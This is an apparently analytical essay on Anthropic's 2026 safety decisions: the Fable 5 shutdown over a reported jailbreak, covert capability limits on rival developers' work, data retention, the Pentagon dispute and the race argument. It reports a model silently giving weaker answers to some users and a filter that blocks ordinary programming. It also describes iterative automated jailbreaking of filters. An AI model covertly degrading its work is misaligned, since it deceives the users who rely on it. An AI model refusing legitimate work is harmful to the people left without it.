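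GPT-5.5 also gave Anthropic a respectable reason to hurry its release, because holding back a model protects fewer people once a rival sells a similar capability. But this argument depends on the two models being about equally dangerous, and Anthropic's own benchmark suggests they weren't.

### Whether the delay was marketing

Calling a model too dangerous to sell is very good advertising, and Ben Thompson, who writes about the technology business, sympathises with people who think Anthropic scares the public to attract attention. In Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, he asks why a company that considered Mythos so dangerous would release Fable at all. He concludes that Anthropic sincerely believes its safety arguments, and that they keep turning out to be good for business. He also accepts that the model's abilities probably justified the cautious rollout.

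The British institute tested Mythos Preview itself and found a clear advance on earlier models, so Anthropic wasn't bluffing about the danger. But the marketing explanation still matters, because holding the model back earned Anthropic praise, attention from governments and close work with some of the largest companies in the world, which could become paying users once their credits ran out. Computing power was also short, so safety and profit may not have conflicted much in April. The episode is therefore weaker evidence than it first seems of what Anthropic would do if restraint brought only losses.

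### The export-control directive

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a government order restricting Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Dario Amodei that the company now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the restriction covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's foreign employees. Breaking the order would bring financial and civil penalties.

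The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Older models such as Opus 4.8 stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. It came ten days after the executive order that left pre-release testing voluntary.

Nationality was a strange basis for the restriction. A jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, and the foreigners who lost access included people defending hospitals and banks. The government presumably used export controls because it already had the power to impose them.

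### What each side said about the bypass

An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that another company had reported jailbreaking Mythos, which alarmed the administration. The administration then asked Anthropic to pause the release, but it did not. The official also said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences. These are different worries, because better filters could deal with a jailbreak but wouldn't protect a weak government network from the model's abilities.

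Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass. It said the demonstration it had seen involved a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic warned that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, it would essentially stop all new releases.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave a fuller account. The report had come from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and is one of its main suppliers of computing power. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a detail missing from the first statement. But every other model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic added that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation considered its safeguards extraordinarily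 strong.

Anthropic has the stronger technical argument, though it supplied nearly all the public evidence. Its comparison with weaker models is probably right, because Amazon and the government both had the report and could have contradicted it.

Anthropic's refusal to pause is harder to judge. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. In April Anthropic had chosen to keep a model from the public for months, but in June it wouldn't withdraw one for a few days when others thought it should. The evidence was much weaker in June, and Anthropic said the model was already available to hundreds of millions of people. But if a company acts on warnings mainly when it agrees with them, everyone still depends on its judgement.

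### How access returned

On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The article also reported the administration's complaint that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to the jailbreak. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

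Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also interrupted ordinary programming work more often, so the fix inconvenienced users over something Anthropic considered harmless. The company promised the government earlier access to its most powerful models and their safeguards, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick could cite these promises as a success for the order, but he has not published the evidence that prompted the order or the standard Anthropic had to meet.

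### The limits on GPT-5.6

OpenAI had sold GPT-5.5 to the public without a long period of restricted access, and it wanted a broad release for GPT-5.6 too. Then two White House offices asked it to start with a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

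OpenAI agreed, but said this wasn't how it preferred to release models. About 20 companies got access on June 26, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The administration approved customers case by case, and TechSpot reported that nobody outside knew the criteria. OpenAI's safety framework hadn't called for these restrictions. The company told Fortune (2026) that Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model, was below its "Critical" threshold for hacking. In tests on Firefox and Chrome, Sol had found the beginnings of an exploit but hadn't produced a working one.

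OpenAI's delay does not show that it was the more cooperative company, because delaying a launch is much easier than withdrawing a product people already use, and OpenAI had just seen what happened after Anthropic refused a request. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 generally on July 9, about two weeks late. A White House official denied that the government had given OpenAI clearance, telling Axios that the company didn't need any (*Scoop*, 2026).

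### Power without a published standard

In June, someone outside an AI company forced a different outcome, which almost never happens when companies regulate themselves. Thompson asks why Anthropic would fight a government that was doing what it had asked for. Anthropic answers that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. No such process exists, which makes this reasonable distinction easy to make.

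The lack of a process hurt both Anthropic and the US government. The government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, so Anthropic could reasonably think it had done what officials expected. Three days after the launch, officials believed they had found a serious problem, but they had no agreed way to show how serious it was. They also had no power stronger than a request but weaker than an order that shut the model down worldwide.

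Anthropic has begun drafting a scale for judging jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon report would have scored very low on the first measure, and both sides could have argued about the score instead of each other's motives. But the scale is voluntary, and the companies that sell the models are writing it. Anthropic promises to start putting new defences in place immediately for the worst jailbreaks, but its June outline gives no score at which a company would have to take a model off the market.

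## Limits on rivals and terms for the Pentagon: two decisions defended as safety

The order to shut off Fable 5 was Anthropic's second clash with the US government in four months. In February, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without limits on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon responded by shutting the company out of defence work. Anthropic made a very different decision when it launched Fable 5, which also served its business interests. It had the model give weaker help to people building rival models, without telling them.

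The company defended both decisions on safety grounds. When safety and profit favor the same decision, outsiders can't tell which one motivated the company, so it helps to compare a decision that was profitable with one that wasn't.

### Limits that users couldn't see

Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5 listed three kinds of request that would trigger the visible switch to Opus 4.8: hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). But *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) points out that Anthropic described a fourth kind only in the 319-page system card. If someone asked for help with "frontier LLM development", such as building the systems that train large language models or designing chips for them, Fable 5 would still answer, but it would do a worse job and the user wouldn't know.

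Anthropic said it could do this by changing the prompt, adding a "steering vector" (numbers that push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction), or giving the model a small amount of extra training. The model would otherwise behave much as usual.

Suppose a graduate student asks Fable 5 how to spread a training run over 500 chips, and the model writes code that works but runs slower than the code it could have written. She might conclude that her idea is bad or that people overrate the model. She couldn't find out that Anthropic had reduced the model's capability.

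Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Those organisations would run into the limits much more often than the 0.03% average. If they sent 1% of all traffic (an invented figure) and received nearly all the weakened answers, about 3% of their answers would be weaker, and they wouldn't know which ones.

Anthropic's stated reason was a concern from its February risk report that Claude might speed up other developers who build equally risky systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Anthropic admitted that it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, but Anthropic argued that technical limits would avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break those terms.

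### Lambert, Ball and Howard

Objections began within hours. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that the visible filters were frustrating but within Anthropic's rights. He objected to the concealment, and called a model that becomes less intelligent without telling him "categorically misaligned AI". He also asked why Anthropic hadn't built a filter that openly downgraded such requests, as it had for hacking.

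Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote with concern that the policy greatly strengthened the claim that AI safety has been "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). If he is right, Anthropic made it harder for anyone to defend restrictions on safety grounds, including necessary ones.

Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast.ai, attacked the logic. Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know* (2026) quotes his argument in full. If a company really wants to stop AI from accelerating its own development, it should promise not to use the best model for frontier research and let everyone else have it. Everyone else would only be catching up, so the frontier wouldn't move. Anthropic had done the reverse. (Howard doesn't want to slow AI research down. He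 was holding Anthropic to its own argument.)

Howard's objection counters only one of Anthropic's two concerns. The company worried about the overall pace of AI development and about powerful models spreading to developers with weak safeguards. Howard's proposal would help with the pace but increase the spread, because it would give everyone the best tool, including careless developers.

But the limits didn't fit the second worry very well either. They applied to anyone doing this kind of work, however careful, and Anthropic described no way for a rival with good safeguards to get full access. Someone who already believed Anthropic was the most careful developer might easily miss this.

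Anthropic justified the limits on rivals by citing the ability of recent models to "accelerate their own development". Elsewhere in the card, it concluded that Mythos 5, the same underlying model, wasn't close to replacing its researchers and hadn't doubled the pace of the company's progress, so the risks it associates with automated research didn't yet apply. Both can be true, since a model might speed research up by a quarter without doubling it. Still, Anthropic limited others' access to research help that it considered too weak for those risks to apply.

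### The case for hiding them, and the reversal

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* offers a better argument for secrecy than Anthropic gave. In many automated jailbreaks, the attacker sends a prompt, sees whether the filter blocks it, changes a few words and tries again. A visible warning shows the attacker that the last attempt failed, whereas a slightly worse answer reveals very little. The British AI Security Institute had already shown that such feedback can lead to a universal jailbreak against Anthropic's filters.

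The same essay points out that this argument applies at least as strongly to hacking and biological weapons, yet Anthropic told users when it had blocked them in those areas. If secrecy was justified anywhere, it should have been justified there. Secrecy also prevents users from reporting mistakes, and Anthropic has relied on such reports to make its filters more accurate. Safety researchers had particular reason to worry because much of their work looks like frontier development, and several of the author's friends couldn't tell whether the limits would apply to them.

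Anthropic backed down on June 10, the day after the launch. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes its apology, "We made the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic said it would now send requests flagged by the filter to Opus 4.8 and tell the user, and would give developers using Claude through their own software a reason for each refusal. It warned that this might mean more false alarms.

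The company kept the restriction itself but added a reason that wasn't in the original passage, saying the limits would also stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips. This reason may well be sincere, but it deserves less weight than if the company had given it before the criticism.

Zvi Mowshowitz takes a middle view in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He thinks Anthropic may legitimately refuse to help rivals build frontier models, even if the motive is partly competitive, but that hiding the refusal was a serious mistake. That seems about right. Anthropic told Fortune that bans on building competing models are standard across the industry, and few people expect a company to help its competitors build their products. Hiding the refusal is harder to defend because customers expect to know whether they are getting the product they paid for.

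According to Anthropic, early versions of the limits made Mythos 5 fail repeatedly at reasoning and show what the company called apparent distress, so staff tracked signs of distress and interviewed Claude models about the plan. Mythos 5 raised concerns, and Anthropic considered the main ones resolved by the launch. The company had evidently taken trouble over whether the limits were acceptable to the model, but within a few hours of the launch, customers were explaining why they found them unacceptable.

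### Thirty days of customers' data

Fable 5 also came with a new rule on data. Some business customers had agreements under which Anthropic deleted their prompts and the model's answers immediately. Under the new rule, Anthropic would keep both for 30 days for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, this overrode the agreements companies had negotiated, and they couldn't opt out. Consumer subscriptions didn't change, because Anthropic already kept consumers' data.

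Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives a reasonable explanation for storing conversations. Some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of one forbidden question, hoping one gets through, and a system that checks each request and then deletes it could miss the pattern. By default, no employee could read the stored conversations. A small group of reviewers could read flagged ones, and a log they couldn't alter recorded each access. Anthropic also promised not to train its models on the data.

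The rule caused problems for many customers, particularly in regulated industries. On September 1, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic announced a compromise it had worked out with more than 100 of them. The customer can store the data in its own cloud account, Anthropic's automated systems scan it for misuse, and warnings go to the customer's staff. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* notes that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier.

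But the new system wasn't ready, and until it was, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with no data retention. In the same announcement, Anthropic insisted that detecting the most sophisticated misuse requires keeping data for a meaningful period. It therefore accepted a gap in a defence it considered necessary, for at least a few weeks and for some of its largest customers. These customers may be unlikely attackers, but Anthropic had cited stolen business credentials as a danger.

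### The terms Anthropic refused

The Pentagon had used Claude in connection with military operations since 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work, but the contract still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans".

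Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline from the appeals court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, directed his department to put the phrase "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on February 26.

The Pentagon's wording would let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose, and the government's lawyers would presumably judge what was lawful. Anthropic's wording prohibited two uses even if those lawyers approved them, so the contract would still restrict autonomous weapons if the law on them turned out to be weak.

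The government went beyond cancelling the contract. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that companies working for the military had to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* quotes two examples from the judge who first reviewed these measures: the National Endowment for the Arts couldn't use Claude to design its website, and a company whose customer service chatbot ran on Claude couldn't be a defence contractor. On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for adversaries of the United States. Three days later his department ordered staff to remove Claude from its systems within 180 days.

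### One win and one loss in court

Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it under two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the wider ban in March and ruled for Anthropic on August 27. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the evidence offered to justify the government's actions as "slim."

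Lin held that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. National security, she wrote, is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) also reports her point that the Pentagon kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage. In May, the administration was looking for ways to use Mythos against cyber threats while defending the designation in court.

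The appeals court in Washington reached a different result under the other law, a 2018 statute on the security of government purchasing. On September 25 it upheld Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that Claude was a security risk in its systems. The court viewed balancing the risks of a new technology as the secretary's job, according to the summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

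One of the Pentagon's arguments didn't depend on Anthropic being hostile. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), the Pentagon said the military couldn't rely on a supplier that might withdraw its product at any time because of its "ideological" views. The military would have some reason to worry about that even if the supplier's motives were excellent. But that worry only justifies buying from someone else, not stopping an arts agency from using Claude.

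On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even when nobody has shown a bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case when Morse (2026) published *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* on November 20. He thinks it probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

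### How much of a sacrifice it was

The refusal harmed Anthropic. In April the appeals court declined to suspend the designation but accepted that the company was likely to "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The wider ban threatened Anthropic's business with every company that sold to the military, and Anthropic couldn't have known in February that a judge would block it.

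The loss was bearable. By April, according to MeriTalk, Anthropic could still work with other agencies, and defence contractors could use Claude outside their Pentagon work. Investors backed the company heavily in May. The refusal may also have helped it recruit researchers who dislike autonomous weapons, though nobody has measured that.

This is still some of the best evidence in Anthropic's favour. The company had a written rule before the dispute started and refused the Pentagon's demand to drop it, even though it couldn't predict what it would lose. Mythos Preview was a weaker test, because no rule covered the decision and computing power was short anyway.

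One fair objection is that Anthropic's military work was already questionable. A company that describes powerful AI as a danger to humanity had supplied it to the military for well over a year, and had relaxed its own terms to do so. The two remaining prohibitions were narrow, and didn't stop the military from using Claude to help a person choose targets or to spy on foreigners, who may value their privacy as much as Americans do. On this view, Anthropic made its important concession when it took the work, and its stand in February protected the limits that remained.

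Anthropic could answer that a company that supplies the Pentagon can insist on limits, while one that refuses leaves the contract to companies that won't. That may be true, but Anthropic makes the same argument for staying at the frontier, and it has the same weakness here, since it can justify almost any work that a less careful company would otherwise do. The argument would be stronger if the Pentagon had eventually accepted the limits, but it removed the supplier that asked for them.

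The case also suggests that external rules may not always make AI safer. The government punished Anthropic in February for refusing to loosen a restriction, and in June for refusing to tighten one. A government that can overrule a company can force it to loosen its restrictions as well as tighten them. If the appeals ruling stands, every AI company that sells to the Pentagon will know that keeping its own safety rules could get it excluded.

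### Thompson's argument, premise by premise

Ben Thompson has a theory that covers both decisions. He wrote it in Stratechery just after the June shutdown, and it comes down to five claims:

1. Competition pushes frontier developers to get close to their users, collect data on how people work, and stay ahead of rivals who would copy them.
2. Anthropic's people sincerely believe that they alone take superintelligence, and therefore its dangers, seriously enough.
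3. Given that belief, whatever strengthens Anthropic makes the world safer, and so does whatever holds other developers back.
4. Anthropic can therefore act in its own interest without feeling that it does.
5. It will also want the final say over how people use AI, even against a government, and people who are sure of their good intentions are dangerous with that much power.

Thompson thinks Anthropic is sincere. He says its safety justifications work because, to the company, "they aren't justifications". He compares it to Apple, which presents every self-serving decision as good for its users and is often right. He also thinks sincerity has made Anthropic stronger than OpenAI, because Anthropic's researchers, mission and sales are aligned, while OpenAI's research lab and consumer business spent years fighting each other.

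Developers face real commercial pressures. They spend enormous sums on models that rivals soon imitate more cheaply, and Thompson cites an estimate that a $200 Claude subscription buys $8,000 worth of use. He thinks Anthropic offers this much partly to collect training data. But OpenAI and Google face the same pressures, so the distinctive part of the theory is the belief in the second claim.

That belief is hard to test from outside, and Thompson probably overstates it. Anthropic wrote that other developers might lack adequate safeguards, which is milder than saying that nobody else should build frontier models. It also gave Google and Microsoft early access to Mythos Preview, although only for cybersecurity. But the theory works nearly as well if Anthropic thinks it is merely more responsible than whoever would take its place, rather than the only responsible developer.

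### The theory and the hidden limits

Thompson's theory explains the hidden limits better than cynicism does. A company that knew it was cheating its customers would probably not have published the method, the targets and the expected share of traffic. Anthropic seems to have considered the limits an ordinary safety measure and to have been surprised by the reaction. Blocking rivals was good for business and could be justified as safety, and nobody with the authority to stop the plan seems to have asked how Anthropic would react if OpenAI did the same to Anthropic's researchers.

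There is some evidence against the perfect unity that Thompson describes. No Anthropic employee seems to have defended the policy in public in the first 24 hours, which was unusual for a company known for open argument. Employees may have disagreed with the policy, or they may have been waiting for the official reply.

The data rule fits less well. Thompson expected that if customers accepted 30-day retention, Anthropic would eventually train on the data it kept, probably in the name of safety. Three months later, Anthropic offered to leave the data with customers instead. A company that mainly wanted data would have kept it. But customers hadn't accepted the rule, so his prediction wasn't properly tested. The episode does show that Anthropic will relax a measure it calls necessary for safety when enough large customers object.

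### The theory and the Pentagon

If Anthropic simply used "safety" as a label for whatever served its interests, it would be expected to have signed Hegseth's contract. It could easily have justified signing on safety grounds, for example by arguing that a careful supplier inside the Pentagon is better than a careless one. Its refusal is therefore strong evidence against the view that the company is purely self-serving.

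Thompson replies that the refusal was about power. He thinks the refusal and the hidden limits both make the claim that Anthropic should decide how people use AI. He adds that by quietly weakening Fable 5 for certain users, Anthropic showed that it could and would alter a model to get its way, which is close to what the Pentagon said it feared. This second point is a good one, because a buyer who reads that a supplier secretly degraded its product for one group of customers will naturally wonder whether it would do the same to others. But the designation came three months before the hidden limits, so it can't have been based on them.

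The first point goes further than the evidence supports. A supplier that refuses certain terms claims a say over its own product, and the Pentagon remained free to buy AI elsewhere. Thompson's conclusion that Anthropic is claiming the final say over AI in general depends on his claim that it wants nobody else at the frontier, which he bases mostly on limits that affected 0.03% of traffic. He also overlooks a difference between the two decisions. Anthropic told the Pentagon openly what it wouldn't do, so the Pentagon could respond, but Fable 5's users had no such chance until Anthropic reversed itself.

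Thompson's theory explains both taking an advantage and giving one up, so it should at least rule something out. It seems to rule out Anthropic letting someone else make a decision when it disagrees with them and nobody is forcing it. That didn't happen in any of the recent cases, because someone had leverage each time. Anthropic made the limits visible after a public outcry, changed the data rule after customers complained, and added a filter it thought unnecessary to get Fable 5 back on sale. But most companies would also give way only under pressure, so these cases don't show that Anthropic keeps control of its decisions because of a belief in safety.

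The timing of two decisions in February is more revealing. On February 24, the day Hegseth made his demand, Anthropic published the policy that withdrew its promise to pause, a rule that might have made it fall behind other leading AI companies. Within three days, it had also lost the Pentagon as a customer because it kept a different rule. Anthropic had independent reasons for each decision and had long planned the first. But together the decisions are what one would expect from people who will give up revenue for safety and who also believe that safety depends on their staying in the lead.

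## How a safety identity can raise or lower caution

Anthropic has believed since its founding that it makes AI safer by staying near the lead. A group of researchers left OpenAI and started the company in 2021, and Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) laid out their reasoning. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes the character the company wants its models to have, repeats the reasoning and calls it a "calculated bet". It goes roughly like this:

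1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not any particular company builds it.
2. Some developers will be more careful than others, so it matters who builds it.
3. A careful developer at the frontier can do safety research that is impossible elsewhere, and can get its rivals to raise their standards.
4. People who worry about AI should therefore build it and compete.

The conclusion sounds like an excuse, but it would more or less follow if the premises were true.

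### Whether powerful AI was coming anyway

The first premise is hard to dispute today. Several American and Chinese companies build models near the frontier, and they wouldn't stop if Anthropic closed tomorrow. The premise was less certain in 2021, and Anthropic's founders had helped make it true. By Anthropic's account, several of them worked out the "scaling laws" in 2019, which showed that models improve predictably with more computing power and data, and the team then led the training of GPT-3. That model showed the industry how much a developer could gain from size alone. Even so, Google and Meta fully committed to large language models only after ChatGPT became popular in late 2022.

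The founders can reply, probably correctly, that Google's researchers had already invented the transformer, the design behind all these models, and that somebody else would soon have tried making one bigger. But the premise is about whether powerful AI arrives, and the founders may have changed when it arrives. A few extra years would help a lot if safety research needs time, and Anthropic itself wrote that it might prefer a transition lasting centuries.

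### Whether a careful company changes much

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms suggests that a developer's values affect its decisions. But the second premise is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's reason for withdrawing its promise to pause. If competition leaves a company no room to stop, it matters less who runs the company, and if there is enough room for values to matter, there should also be some room to slow down. Anthropic's best answer is that competition leaves limited room, so a careful company can pay for better safeguards or turn down a contract but can't stop competing for years. That answer is coherent, but it makes the second premise much more modest.

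Anthropic argued that the worst problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. Constitutional AI, for example, has a model criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles, and small models criticise too poorly for this to work. Anthropic also expected that only large models could provide convincing evidence that large models are dangerous.

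These are good reasons for safety researchers to have access to the best models, but weaker reasons for their employer to sell one. The British AI Security Institute tests frontier models without building any. But it depends on developers for access and doesn't decide how they train their models, so researchers who want to change the training need to work with a company that does it. Anthropic said it feared that careful researchers would end up "far behind the frontier", but a company could avoid that while staying a little behind.

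In *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, his notes on the essay, Matuschak objected that Anthropic never explained why other labs would pay attention to its safety work. That objection looks weaker now, because other developers published safety frameworks after Anthropic did and legislators built on them. His other objection remains stronger. He pointed out that the founders, funders and employees would all have enormous incentives to speed up, and that Anthropic didn't say how it would resist them. Karnofsky later described much the same problem from inside the company in his account of the pressure on Anthropic's testers.

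### Whether joining speeds up the race

Anthropic knew that it might accelerate what it feared, and at first it acted on that worry. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic began offering Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. It is impressive that a young company gave up a chance to be first when no rule required it. But the restraint probably didn't slow the industry much, because it lasted only until another company released a chatbot.

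An example with invented numbers shows what the founding argument requires. Suppose the first company to build extremely powerful AI would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, or 6% if that company were a careful newcomer. The newcomer has a 25% chance of being first.

| | Risk if the newcomer is first | Risk if a rival is first | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The newcomer stays out** | n/a | 10% | 10% |
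| **It enters and nothing else changes** | 6% | 10% | 9% |
| **It enters, and the faster race adds 2 points to everyone's risk** | 8% | 12% | 11% |
| **The same, but rivals copy its methods and cut their risk by 4 points** | 8% | 8% | 8% |

Unless rivals learn from the newcomer, its entry reduces the risk by at most one percentage point, and a slightly faster race cancels that gain. The argument for entering therefore depends much more on influencing rivals than on beating them. It also weakens if the newcomer overestimates its own safety. If the newcomer thinks its risk is 6% but it is really 9%, entering reduces the risk by only a quarter of a point, even if the race doesn't speed up.

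The strongest reply to the worry that Anthropic sped up the AI race is that staying in the race could be right even if entering it in 2021 was a mistake. Several companies are now competing hard, and if one of them dropped out, the pace would change less than the average level of care.

William Saunders, a former OpenAI safety researcher, doesn't think this settles the matter. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, he says a company is racing when it does something that would otherwise be bad because it thinks the world is better off if it wins. This counts as racing even if its rivals wouldn't slow down. He wants racers to write down when they would stop, check that the race really is close, and estimate how bad a rival's victory would be. He also wants the benefits to far exceed the harms, perhaps tenfold, because the company may have miscalculated. In the table's last row, the benefit is 4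 points and the harm is 2, so the newcomer would fail his test.

Anthropic said it would warn others and push for a halt if safety turned out to be close to impossible. It promised to act as though this might be the case until it had good evidence otherwise, but it didn't specify what result would show that safety was close to impossible.

### What an identity can do

In 1985, Stuart Albert and David Whetten defined organisational identity as what members consider central, distinctive and enduring about their organisation, which became the standard definition among researchers. Their essay was theoretical and reported no experiment or effect size. Its most useful idea here is the hybrid identity. They described the modern research university as part church and part business, and its members can believe in both parts until something forces them to choose. A safety organisation that sells AI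 is also a hybrid. The theory suggests watching for moments when its safety and commercial identities conflict, but it doesn't predict which will prevail.

A company's identity also affects who applies to work there. For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, three economists set up a real company and studied more than 1,100 job seekers. They told some that the work would help underprivileged children and told others only about data entry. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire*, mentioning the children raised interest in the job by 26%, while offering $15 an hour instead of $11 raised it by 33%. The people who took the job for its social purpose also worked faster and for longer.

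A safety mission probably attracts researchers in a similar way, since many could earn plenty elsewhere. But the experiment measured enthusiasm for analysing street photographs, and a company that wants to be careful also needs people who will tell their boss to delay a launch. Researchers drawn by the mission may also be slow to notice that the company has drifted from it, because they gave up other things to join.

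### People who object and people who leave

Saunders worked at OpenAI for three years, by the end on its Superalignment team, which was trying to find ways to control systems smarter than people. He saw both the strength and the weakness of relying on staff. A draft of OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework defined a "Critical" level of risk, which included a model that could do AI research entirely by itself and might set off runaway self-improvement. The draft left open whether OpenAI would release such a model. A senior executive asked staff, in effect, whether they couldn't imagine wanting to release it.

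Saunders and several colleagues, who had joined OpenAI because they cared about safety, argued that it should promise not to release models at the High or Critical level unless it could reduce the risk. They got the rule changed, and Saunders credits OpenAI for making the promise. The promise was easier to make because OpenAI had no such model to sell.

He remained uneasy that the chief executive would decide whether a model was safe enough. He felt that leaders ignored his proposals, lost trust in them after the board crisis of November 2023, and eventually resigned. Many others left too. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team, resigned in the same week, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike said publicly that safety had come second to products. The promise remained in the framework, but according to Saunders, those who left include many or all of the people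 who had argued against releasing Critical models.

A resignation puts pressure on a company if losing the person hurts the company and the person can explain why they left. OpenAI's exit agreements discouraged such explanations by threatening departing employees with the loss of vested shares, sometimes worth millions of dollars, if they criticised the company. Current staff didn't know about the agreements. Saunders had planned to leave quietly, and says the agreements destroyed his remaining trust in the company. OpenAI began to withdraw them after they became public.

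Saunders is one unhappy former employee, and people change jobs for many reasons. Leike joined Anthropic soon after resigning from OpenAI, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, followed that August. But Schulman said that OpenAI had supported safety research and that he wanted to do more of it himself. He left Anthropic about six months later. The moves show that Anthropic's identity attracts people who care about safety, but not that those people changed what it released.

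The moves may not have made the industry safer either. Suppose two companies each have six employees willing to fight a reckless launch, and it takes five to stop one. If three of the six move from the first company to the second, the second has nine and looks more admirable, but the first has only three, too few to stop a launch. The moves could still help overall, because nine people might achieve things that six couldn't, such as a new safety method that both companies adopt. But a company that attracts most of the worried employees should also consider the effect on the companies they left.

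### Reputation and embarrassment

When a company advertises its caution, outsiders can punish it by damaging that reputation. Economists would call the reputation a hostage, meaning something valuable that a company puts at risk to make its promises credible. Anthropic's quick retreat over Fable 5's hidden limits shows how this can work. The charge that it was abusing the idea of safety would have hurt a company less if it had never claimed to be unusually honest. But critics could make the charge only because Anthropic had disclosed the limits itself, and a reputation offers little protection against things outsiders can't see.

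Employees may also find it harder to behave badly when their employer has told them what it stands for. Burbano and Chiles (2022) tested this in *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct* by hiring 3,907 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small jobs. The workers had to enter text on five interior designers' websites. For a bonus, they could phone the designers and report their answers to a survey. The researchers secretly owned the websites and phone numbers and never answered a call, so they knew any reported answers were made up.

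The researchers told some workers that the employer valued honesty and fairness, told others that it gave 5% of its profits to good causes, and told the rest neither. They also warned half of the workers that someone would check 5% of the jobs. About 20% of all the workers skipped at least one website, and fewer than 8% claimed a false bonus. Both statements reduced misconduct, and so did the warning. But the statements added very little among workers who got the warning, perhaps because it made them feel that the employer didn't trust them.

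This is decent evidence that a company's stated values can restrain its staff. It also suggests that outside checks, such as audits, might weaken the trust that makes some employees careful. But the warning reduced misconduct by itself, so the finding is no reason for a company to go without checks.

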